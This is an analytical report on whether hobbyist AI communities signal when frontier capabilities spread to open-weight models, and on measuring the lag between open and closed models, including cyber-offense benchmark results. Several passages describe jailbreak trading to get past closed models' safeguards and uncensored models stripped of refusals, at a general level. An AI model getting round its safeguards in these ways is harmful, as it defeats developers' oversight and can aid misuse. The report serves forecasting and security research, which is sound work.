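# Hobbyist AI communities as early warning of when frontier capabilities become widely available

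## What hobbyist AI communities do and what they might warn of

Hobbyist AI communities are loose groups of people who run, modify and test artificial intelligence models for fun, out of curiosity or for small personal projects. They publish much of their work on public forums and file-sharing sites, including modified models, software, test results and advice. Nearly all of it is dated, so readers can estimate when people outside the big laboratories first achieved a given capability.

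Governments, AI developers and computer-security teams have a practical interest in knowing when frontier capabilities will become widely available. New abilities usually appear first in closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service or a partner's. The developer can watch for misuse, block some requests and suspend accounts. Later a comparable ability appears in an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, point out that people can then use and modify the model without the original developer's oversight. Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the first model that has it to many people outside the developer's control. If a security team knew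 some months ahead that a skill at breaking into software was about to spread in this way, it could use the time to fix the software. Whether the traces hobbyists leave can give that kind of notice is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on which hobbyists and which traces are considered.

### Three kinds of community

The best-studied group consists of people who run models on their own computers. Many of them meet on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's Llama models. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, covering March 2023 to January 2025, and closely read a sample of the busiest threads. Its members include casual users, enthusiasts and professionals. They like keeping private data at home, and they like that nobody changes the model overnight. Running costs matter too. One member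 estimated that processing eight billion tokens (fragments of words) cost $20 in electricity at home, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Others were tired of models refusing requests. Members also complained that installation was hard and that open models generally trailed closed ones.

Hobbyists largely use two free programs. llama.cpp runs language models on ordinary computers, and Ollama downloads and starts a model from its own online catalogue with a single command. Both rely heavily on quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it fits on smaller hardware. Seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 3.5 gigabytes at four bits, which a laptop can hold, usually with some loss of quality. The usual file format for these compressed models is GGUF, which r/LocalLLaMA members endorsed as a standard after repeated format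 changes had broken their setups. These hobbyists leave traces in forum posts, changes to the tools' public code, and new catalogue entries.

A second group fine-tunes models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples to change what they do, and shares the results. The main venue is Hugging Face, a hosting site that held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing which models descend from which. Civitai plays a similar role for image generation. People on these sites also publish adapters (small add-on files that alter a model), merges (blends of several models' parameters) and the products of distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some publish uncensored models, which are open-weight models altered so they no longer refuse harmful requests. Others specialise in repackaging, which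 is republishing someone else's model in a compressed, ready-to-run format.

Hugging Face pages often name the model from which a new one derives, so researchers can draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, shows one tree in which a single IBM model has 146 descendants. But *modelDNA* cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent, and researchers must take the existing documentation on trust. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) gives 2 March 2022 as the earliest creation date on the platform, so researchers can't use the platform's creation dates to order earlier events.

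The third group trades jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an unmodified model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Closed models are natural targets, since their users cannot retrain them. Traders meet on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service with many invitation-only servers. The record is much thinner than on Hugging Face. Moderators delete threads, chats have no general public archive, and anyone with a working prompt has a reason to keep it quiet, because the developer may block it once it circulates. An observer can also learn little from a single success. Bengio and colleagues cite an exercise in which participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models' safeguards, and developers' own figures showed that attackers given ten tries got through about half the time.

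### Why early signals seem plausible

The argument for watching enthusiasts is older than current AI. Ordinary customers are poor judges of products unlike anything they have used. In *Lead Users*, the economist Eric von Hippel (1986) therefore proposed that market researchers ask people whose present needs would become general months or years later, and described these people as a "need-forecasting laboratory". *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) defines lead users as people who face a need well before the bulk of the market does and who stand to gain a lot from a solution. The second condition matters because people with much to gain often build something themselves.

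von Hippel and Glen Urban tried the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards. They first picked a trend, the packing of ever more components onto a board, and then questioned 136 users about where they stood on it. A statistical grouping of the answers separated 38 lead users from 98 others. Of the lead users, 87% had built their own design system, against 1% of the rest, and on average they had started with computer-aided design in 1973 rather than 1980. Experts from five lead-user firms then specified an ideal system, restricted to features that at least one of them had already made work. Finally, 71 users compared this specification with their own system, the best commercial product and an odd system for curved boards, which was there to catch respondents who would pick anything exotic. The lead users' design was the first choice of 78.6%; the commercial product got 4.9%.

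The result is encouraging, but it concerns stated preferences at one moment. Nobody measured how long the market took to follow, which is what a warning system needs. Von Hippel also warned that early users' needs typically differ somewhat from those of the later market, even though the two groups agreed about circuit boards. This is relevant to AI because Lee and colleagues found people using uncensored models for horror fiction and erotic role-play, and what those users want may be a poor guide to what a fraudster will want.

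Hobbyists' habit of publishing their work is a separate reason for optimism. Lee and colleagues draw on von Hippel's later account of user innovation networks, in which people solve their own problems, reveal the solutions freely and can pass them on cheaply. They describe one member who released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but lacked the computing power to make larger versions. Other members donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared them on the forum in several quantized formats. A company would have done most of this in private, but on the forum an outsider could see what members wanted, what they lacked and what they released as it happened.

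The volunteers did not train the underlying model. Hobbyists who want a much stronger base model generally have to wait for someone else to release one, whereas an engineer who wanted better circuit-board software could write it. Lead-user theory therefore gives better grounds for using hobbyists to predict what people will do with a capability than to predict when it will arrive.

### Who is not a hobbyist

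The open-weight models that hobbyists use usually come from well-funded companies. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was close to completing a funding round at a valuation of just over $30 billion (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*). Weeks later, Reuters' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* put its valuation in an ongoing round at $50 billion. DeepSeek's founder runs a hedge fund that could pay for years of research, but the company still raised $7.4 billion from investors in June. Z.ai, whose shares have traded in Hong Kong since January, makes GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the cybersecurity index in *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI.

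*HobbyLM* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) describes what enthusiasts can train from scratch with public data and rented processors. The largest language model in that family has 1.04 billion parameters. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 2,700 times as many. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability, but a gap that large is strong evidence of a real difference. The r/LocalLLaMA members whom Lee and colleagues studied don't dispute it, and one observed that making a good model was no longer "something that can be done in a garage".

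Download figures can make hobbyists look increasingly important. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that companies' share fell from around 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17% to 39%. Much of this activity involves adapting existing models. Three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues note that a download of an adapted model can be credited either to the adapter or to the maker of the original, and that choice affects how important hobbyists appear.

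The boundary is also blurred because some r/LocalLLaMA members sell customised models to businesses and some repackagers have companies behind them. For early warning, the useful distinction is between people who can produce a new frontier-class base model and people who can only work on one after its release. The frontier is the best performance of any publicly released model at a given date. A handful of companies largely decide when the next strong open-weight model comes out, and home users mostly find out when everyone else does.

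### Four dates

"Widely available" can mean several things, and a signal that comes early for one of them may be hopelessly late for another. Four dates keep them apart:

1. A closed model first shows the capability.
2. An open-weight model matches it.
3. A model with the capability runs in ready-to-use form on ordinary hardware.
4. Many people use the capability outside the original developer's control, some of them to do harm.

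Each date needs a test chosen in advance, such as a score on a named set of problems, or people will argue about whether the open model matched the closed one. All the dates must also track the same capability, because the frontier keeps moving and one capability may reach date 1 in the same month that an older one reaches date 3.

Lag is the time between date 1 and when an open-weight model or a model run at home reaches the same level. Epoch AI estimates it at about four months for open-weight models in 2026 and a year or less for models that fit on consumer hardware. The US telecommunications agency NTIA calls the time from date 1 to date 2 the policymaking runway and has asked for leading indicators of when it ends.

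The gap between dates 2 and 3 depends on the model's size. If a company releases a small model, volunteers can compress it quickly and people can run it at home soon afterwards. A model as big as K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, more than forty times the memory of a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes. If a capability first appears in a model that large, date 3 usually doesn't come until a different, smaller model can do the same thing.

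The gap between dates 3 and 4 is the hardest to measure. Longpre and colleagues compared the sizes of models that developers created with those that people downloaded, and inferred that use may trail development by more than a year. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median went only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority with powerful hardware pulled the average up, which suggests that what an enthusiast can run at home may be far ahead of common use. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since someone may download a model and never open it, or serve thousands of people from a single copy.

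### Lead time and kinds of indicator

Lead time is the date of the event minus the date on which the signal could have been recognised:

lead time = date of event − date of recognition

The second term is easy to get wrong because a claim can appear well before anyone confirms it. Suppose a hobbyist uploads a model on 1 March and claims that it matches a closed system, outside testers confirm the claim on 20 March, and wide use begins on 10 April. The lead time is 21 days. Counting from the upload would give 40, but for the first 19 of those days observers had only an unverified claim. In September 2024 the promoters of Reflection-70B presented it as a breakthrough in fine-tuning. *modelDNA* recounts that the claim stood until community members compared the model's parameters with those of existing models and found that it did not hold up, so a warning based on the announcement would have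 been false.

Economists classify statistics by when they turn relative to the business cycle, and signals from hobbyist AI communities can be classified the same way. A leading indicator changes before the event of interest, early enough to act on, as building permits tend to fall before a recession. A coincident indicator, such as employment, changes with the event, and a lagging indicator, such as the average length of unemployment, changes afterwards. The label depends on the event, so the appearance of a compressed copy of a new model on Hugging Face lags date 2, roughly coincides with date 3, and might lead date 4.

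### Which signal could come before which date

By definition, people can upload modified versions of an open-weight model only after that model exists. If a fine-tuned upload is itself the first open model to match the closed one, its release is date 2, not a sign that comes before it. Even a rapid rise in the number of uncensored models is therefore not an early warning that an open-weight match for that capability is coming.

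| Trace | Earliest point it can appear | Date it might precede |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks of the closed model | Date 1 | Date 4, by revealing demand |
| Attempts to reproduce the closed system | Usually soon after date 1 | Date 2 |
| Leaked plans or code for a coming open model | Before its release | Date 2 |
| Leaked parameters of the closed model | Date 2, which the leak itself brings about | Dates 3 and 4 |
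| Uploads of fine-tuned or uncensored versions | Date 2 | Date 4, sometimes date 3 |
| Repackaged copies and catalogue entries | Date 2 | Date 4 |

Reproduction attempts are the most interesting candidates for date 2, because people make them before anyone has succeeded and often discuss the failures in public. Their value probably depends on where the capability comes from. One r/LocalLLaMA member built an open clone of the AI search engine Perplexity that works with a model on the user's own machine. Much of a search tool's capability comes from the software around the model, and a hobbyist may well reproduce that kind of capability before a company does. Home attempts to reproduce a capability that comes from training a very large model show little more than that people are interested in it.

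A leak of a closed model's parameters gives no advance warning of date 2, because anyone can download them once they circulate freely. Information about a forthcoming open release can give some warning. Lee and colleagues urge developers to make sure that new models work with community tools from the first day. To do so, a company has to prepare the supporting code beforehand, and if it submits that code to a public project such as llama.cpp, attentive hobbyists can see that a model is coming. They might get days or weeks of notice, though the code may not show how capable the model will be.

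Jailbreaks don't fit neatly into the chain. They can appear within hours of date 1 and let some people use the capability in forbidden ways long before any open-weight model has it, but the developer still controls the service and can fix the vulnerability. Jailbreaks may still be useful as evidence of demand, because if many people go to some trouble to extract one kind of help from a closed model, they are likely to want it from an open one.

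Uploads could in principle still warn of date 4, but an early piece of evidence is discouraging. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a 2026 survey, found that new applications using uncensored models on the code-sharing site GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, as Ollama's catalogue matured and some months before uploads of newly uncensored models jumped in November. This suggests that ease of installation mattered more than the number of models available, in which case repackaged copies and catalogue entries would give better warning than raw upload counts. However, this is a single case, and it concerns applications, three quarters of which 10a Labs classed as ambiguous in purpose, so it is weak evidence about when harm followed.

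The hypothesis to test therefore has two parts. Hobbyist activity, especially repackaging, can give usable lead time on date 4, but it can do so on date 2 only through reproduction attempts and leaks of coming releases. The claim about date 4 fails if misuse rises before uploads do, or if uploads repeatedly surge and no misuse follows. The claim about date 2 fails if most reproductions arrive after a funded company has already released a matching model.

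## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Published estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about two months to about ten, and testers have placed the same model two, five and eight months behind. Most of the spread comes from what people tested and how they counted, so a lag in months means little without its method. All the methods take the level an open-weight model has reached and count how much earlier closed models reached it. They differ mainly in how they define the level.

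### Matching scores on an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, such as a few hundred software bugs to repair, with a scoring rule. Since no benchmark covers everything a model can do, several organisations combine many benchmarks into one score. One such score is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150.

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared when the best open-weight model and the best model of any kind first reached each score that both had achieved. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch reported it as about three months. Individual gaps varied much more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for some weeks in the summer of 2024.

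The scores contain some error, so models can count as level without having equal scores. Epoch treated Llama 3.1 405B, at 128 points, as tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, because the difference was not statistically significant.

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI measured the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. To judge significance, Epoch drew random resamples of its benchmark results and refitted the index to each one. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points.

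The 5% rule is generous, since an open-weight model can pass it while probably still being somewhat worse than the closed one. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The increase from three months in October to four in May is therefore weak evidence that the gap is widening. Epoch also changed its procedure between the two estimates, and four months lies well inside the earlier confidence interval. Old scores shift too, because Epoch refits the index as new results come in. The score for Moonshot's Kimi K2 of July 2025 rose from 134.8 in the October edition to 140.6 in the May edition, so comparing scores across editions will show progress that didn't happen.

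The latest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. This method makes no allowance for near-ties, and it puts Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind, whereas Epoch had it level. Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 95 days behind.

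Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. At release it was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that had first reached its score of 337. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the best downloadable model was then 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights appeared on 1 December, so in this case the developer's nationality affected the lag more than the extra month did.

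The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day each day, then drops suddenly when a stronger open-weight model comes out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle, and found it at 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026, compared with Epoch's average of 8. A daily average like Epoch's includes the time between releases, so it will normally be higher than a figure measured on release day.

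A model's announcement date can differ from the date its weights are released. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls. Until the weights are out, the model is closed for practical purposes. Using the announcement date would therefore introduce a two-week error, which is large when the lag being measured may be only 64 days.

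### Timing each threshold

An index can rise because of progress in one field while another stands still. Threshold timing avoids this by taking one benchmark at a time. The analyst sets marks along the scale, say at every 5% of the maximum score, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each mark and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several marks on its release on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025. The gap at each of those shared marks was 130 days, or about 4.3 months, the same as Raschka's index gives for R1.

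A 2026 comparison applied this procedure to 17 benchmarks and collected about 110 usable gaps. If the same pair of models accounted for several marks on one benchmark, the analysts counted the pair once. They discarded a gap if an important model had never been tested on the benchmark and would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions about what to discard, and the analysts overruled it in a few cases, each time to restore a data point.

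Researchers found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose owners withhold the questions. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

The procedure can overstate the lag. When an open-weight model is the first to pass a low mark, it is assigned the full time since a closed model first passed that mark, even if it also passes higher marks that closed models reached more recently. Kimi K2.5 received a ten-month gap on one benchmark in this way, although the model itself was less than ten months behind. The first model to pass a mark has also often had a lucky run. Benchmark owners tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a mark early by luck and lengthens the measured lag.

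For some capabilities, task length is a more natural scale than percentages. The research organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can do tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best open-weight model can do a seven-hour task, the best closed one can do a task of about twelve hours. Mozilla also found that task length doubles faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the lag would shrink, but trends this short give little reason to expect that they will.

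### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Averages treat a percentage point on an easy benchmark like a percentage point on a hard one, and they break down when models have taken different tests. Psychologists met the same problem with school exams and developed item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, uses a simple version in which models take the place of students. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the formula:

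probability that model i solves task j = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance of solving the task. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the chance is about 73%. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. Since each task has its own difficulty, two models can go on the same scale even if they attempted different tasks, provided enough tasks overlap.

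CAISI then rescales its estimates so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. To express the gap in months, CAISI plotted its estimates against release dates and compared V4 Pro with earlier leading American models. V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

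This fit used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and weighted five domains equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI compared the best American models with the best Chinese ones. That compares closed models with open-weight ones only while the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and it leaves out American open-weight models such as Ergo.

The formula's main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability level, which assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, 97% to 92%, but trailed it on PortBench, CAISI's test of rewriting programs in another language, 44% to 60%. A single ability level can't represent both results, so the estimate of "eight months behind" is a compromise between them.

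It helps to fit domains separately because a model can trail further in one than in another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) made one fit for overall capability and another for cyber skills. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, released in February. It was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber skills, the field that worries governments most.

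### The lag in cyber skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' cyber skills in two ways. Its narrow tasks test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, at levels from technically minded novice to expert. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

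According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers cyber ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few of them. A model that stalls on one may also lack persistence rather than hacking skill.

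AISI warned against projecting its result forward. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had ever recorded, and the open-weight models it tested had not yet matched them.

Kimi K3 was the next candidate. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a few days before the model's weights were due to be released. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome on that test, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step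 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finish six or seven times in ten. K3 passes the test for date 2 if an open-weight model only has to complete the range once, but falls far short if it has to succeed more often than not. The range also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a full completion doesn't show that a model could successfully attack a well-run company.

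Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, the security company's set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and within months K3 became the first open-weight model to do so. K3 had no confirmed success on the company's hardest suite, which requires open-ended research into flaws in real software.

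Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then took the lead among open-weight models. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic, which published their analysis, had announced that ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber version of the ECI.

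The two findings are compatible, because an open-weight model may acquire a new kind of skill fairly soon and still use it less well than the closed model that had it first. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for some caution about its account, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry's figure is not enough to show that the gap has widened again since AISI measured it in July. The closed frontier jumped in between, which could well explain the larger figure, but so could the change of test.

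### DeepSeek V4 Pro under each method

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and estimates of its lag behind closed models varied widely with the test used. Epoch had no ECI score for it in May. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and matched it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older. Other tests gave much longer lags.

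| Test | Closed model it was compared with | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI's range The Last Ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better | About 7 or more |
| CAISI's estimate over five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |

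Even on a single benchmark, the measured lag can depend on which score is used as the threshold. CAISI measured 46% for V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose owners keep the test questions mostly private. A score around that level passes several thresholds at once. Closed models had passed the higher ones in November 2025, five months before V4 Pro, and some of the lower ones eight or nine months before it. These figures are approximate because CAISI averages the scores differently from the benchmark's owners.

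The disagreement also affects whether an early warning counts as correct. An open-weight model matched Opus 4.6 on 24 April 2026 by DeepSeek's benchmarks, but none had yet done so by CAISI's. Suppose hobbyist activity in March had led someone to predict that an open-weight model would match Opus 4.6 within two months. That prediction would be correct by DeepSeek's benchmarks, with several weeks of lead time, but a false alarm by CAISI's unless another model matched Opus 4.6 in time.

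### Why the answers differ

Much of the difference between two months and eight probably comes from models doing better on familiar tests. Benchmark questions that circulate on the internet can end up in a model's training data, which testers call contamination. Developers can also train models on similar questions without copying any. CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit this pattern. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by one percentage point on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of science questions, and by five on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs. It trailed by 16 points on PortBench, which CAISI has never published, and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2.

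A similar discrepancy appeared with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming benchmark that the developer could not have seen. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, described Kimi K3 as brittle outside popular benchmarks and therefore suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to them too. Closed developers are also tempted to do this, but Epoch AI considers it plausible that open-weight developers do it more, and lists this among the reasons its four-month estimate may be too low.

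Contamination can't be the whole explanation. V4 Pro was 14 points behind Opus 4.6 even on CAISI's set of security puzzles, which is public. Private benchmarks also tend to contain different kinds of task. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the reasoning tests showed the largest gap, but all three were private, so the comparison can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of reasoning. Secrecy is sometimes incomplete in a way that favours closed models. OpenAI had access to part of the private mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the owners of the ARC puzzles have to send them to closed models through the developers' services. Where that raised closed models' scores, the private-benchmark lag of 8 to 10 months is an overestimate.

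Some tests have also become too easy to separate the leading models. On one university's mathematics competition, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% and Opus 4.6 scored 95%. A model can match the frontier on such a test even if it trails in capability, so an index that includes several of these tests will understate the lag.

The choice of tasks can reverse the trend. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the gap narrowed from nearly ten months at the end of 2024 to between two and three and a half months in 2026, but the 17-benchmark comparison found that it grew over much the same period. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed how both can happen. Across 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and almost flat, but coding had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while most other lags had grown a little. Dborin also fitted a straight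 line to the lags on the Intelligence Index. It reached zero on 3 December 2026, which Dborin jokingly offered as the date when open-weight models would catch up. Raschka happened to measure the gap on a related index that day and found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

Fixed benchmarks keep comparisons consistent, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that no single set can measure all historical models fairly. The Intelligence Index supports this, because its problems are hard enough for current models that 2023 models score close to zero and their order is largely noise. yaroslavvb had to remove one small model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above several stronger models of its time.

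The lag is different again on visual tasks. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones at reasoning from photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. A government that fears a particular misuse should measure the lag on tasks that resemble it, because the general figure could be wrong by several months in either direction.

An open-weight model can also score too low because of how testers run it. A closed model runs on its developer's machines, but testers of an open-weight model may host it themselves or rent it from a third party, and a faulty or overly compressed installation can lower the score without anyone noticing. Private benchmarks are especially prone to this error because their owners often avoid the Chinese developers' own services to keep their questions secret. CAISI downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, ran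 them on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain its eight-month estimate.

Scores also depend on test settings. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out the answer format that Z.ai recommends. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, and the joint assessment two weeks later gave it 24%, so small differences between models may disappear when a test is repeated. AISI's findings were more robust in one respect, because the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI repeated its narrow tasks with 20 times as many tokens per task and a larger set of tasks.

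Equal token budgets can cost very different amounts, however. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4 Pro. At those rates, a user could make about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for the cost of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts may not help with tasks that a model cannot do at all, but for tasks it sometimes solves, the lag for a user with a fixed sum to spend is probably shorter than the published one.

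Finally, the lag is usually measured from a closed model's public release, and laboratories have often had the capability for some time by then. Raschka and Epoch both mention this as a limit on their figures. Mythos Preview is harder to date because, according to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic announced it but gave it only to trusted defenders. For a warning system, the announcement is the better starting point, since that is when outsiders first know the capability exists. This makes the lag longer than if it were measured from the public release of the first comparable model.

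### Gaps that are still open

Every figure so far measures the backward-looking gap, which is the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight model matches. People who have just seen a new closed model usually want to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long it will take an open-weight model to match the new one. The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 can serve as either. They show how far behind open-weight models were in January 2025. They are also how long the head start of September 2024 would last, which nobody could have known that September.

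The time open-weight models took to match earlier closed models predicts how long they will take to match today's best one only if the lag is stable. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi's 64-day lag applies to its own score. Open-weight models had not yet reached the scores between 337 and 368, so the lags for those scores were still unknown. If closed models have recently started improving faster, the measured lag can stay short while the difference in ability grows.

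Averaging only the completed gaps biases the result downward, because longer gaps are more likely to be unfinished. Statisticians call these unfinished observations censored. The same problem arises in medical trials that end with some patients still alive, where dropping those patients would make the treatment look worse than it is.

Suppose three gaps closed after 4, 5 and 6 months, and two others are still open after 7 and 9 months. The closed gaps average 5 months. But both open gaps have already lasted longer than any closed one, so 5 months is too low an estimate of the average for all five.

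A simple correction assumes that an open gap has the same chance of closing in every month, however long it has lasted. Call this monthly rate λ. Together the five gaps have been open for 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 9 = 31 months, and in that time three of them closed. The likelihood of this record is proportional to λ³e^(−31λ), which is greatest when λ = 3/31. The average length of a gap is then 1/λ:

average gap = total months open / number of gaps closed = 31/3 ≈ 10.3 months

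The estimate has doubled even though no more open-weight models have caught up. It depends heavily on the assumption that gaps close at a constant rate, which is not very realistic. Training a competitive model takes time, so an open-weight match is less likely in the first month than in the fifth. If gaps closed at a constant rate and lasted 10.3 months on average, about a third would close within 4 months, but in the example none closed before the fourth month.

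Another method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, does not assume that gaps close at a constant rate. For each closure, in order, it calculates the share of still-open gaps that closed at that point. One of five closed at 4 months, one of the remaining four at 5, and one of the remaining three at 6. The share lasting longer than 6 months is therefore 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 40%, and the median gap is 6 months. None of the slowest 40% has closed, so how long they will last is unknown. With so few data, a forecaster may be able to say only that there is an even chance of a match within about six months, with no reliable upper limit.

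The 17-benchmark comparison handles the problem differently, by assigning each gap to the date when an open-weight model closed it. Recent and older gaps are therefore measured the same way, and gaps that are still open don't distort the trend. This gives a fair history of catching up, but applying its figures of 4 to 6 or 8 to 10 months to today's top closed models assumes that the next catch-up will take about as long as the previous ones.

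## Tracking when a capability runs on a home computer

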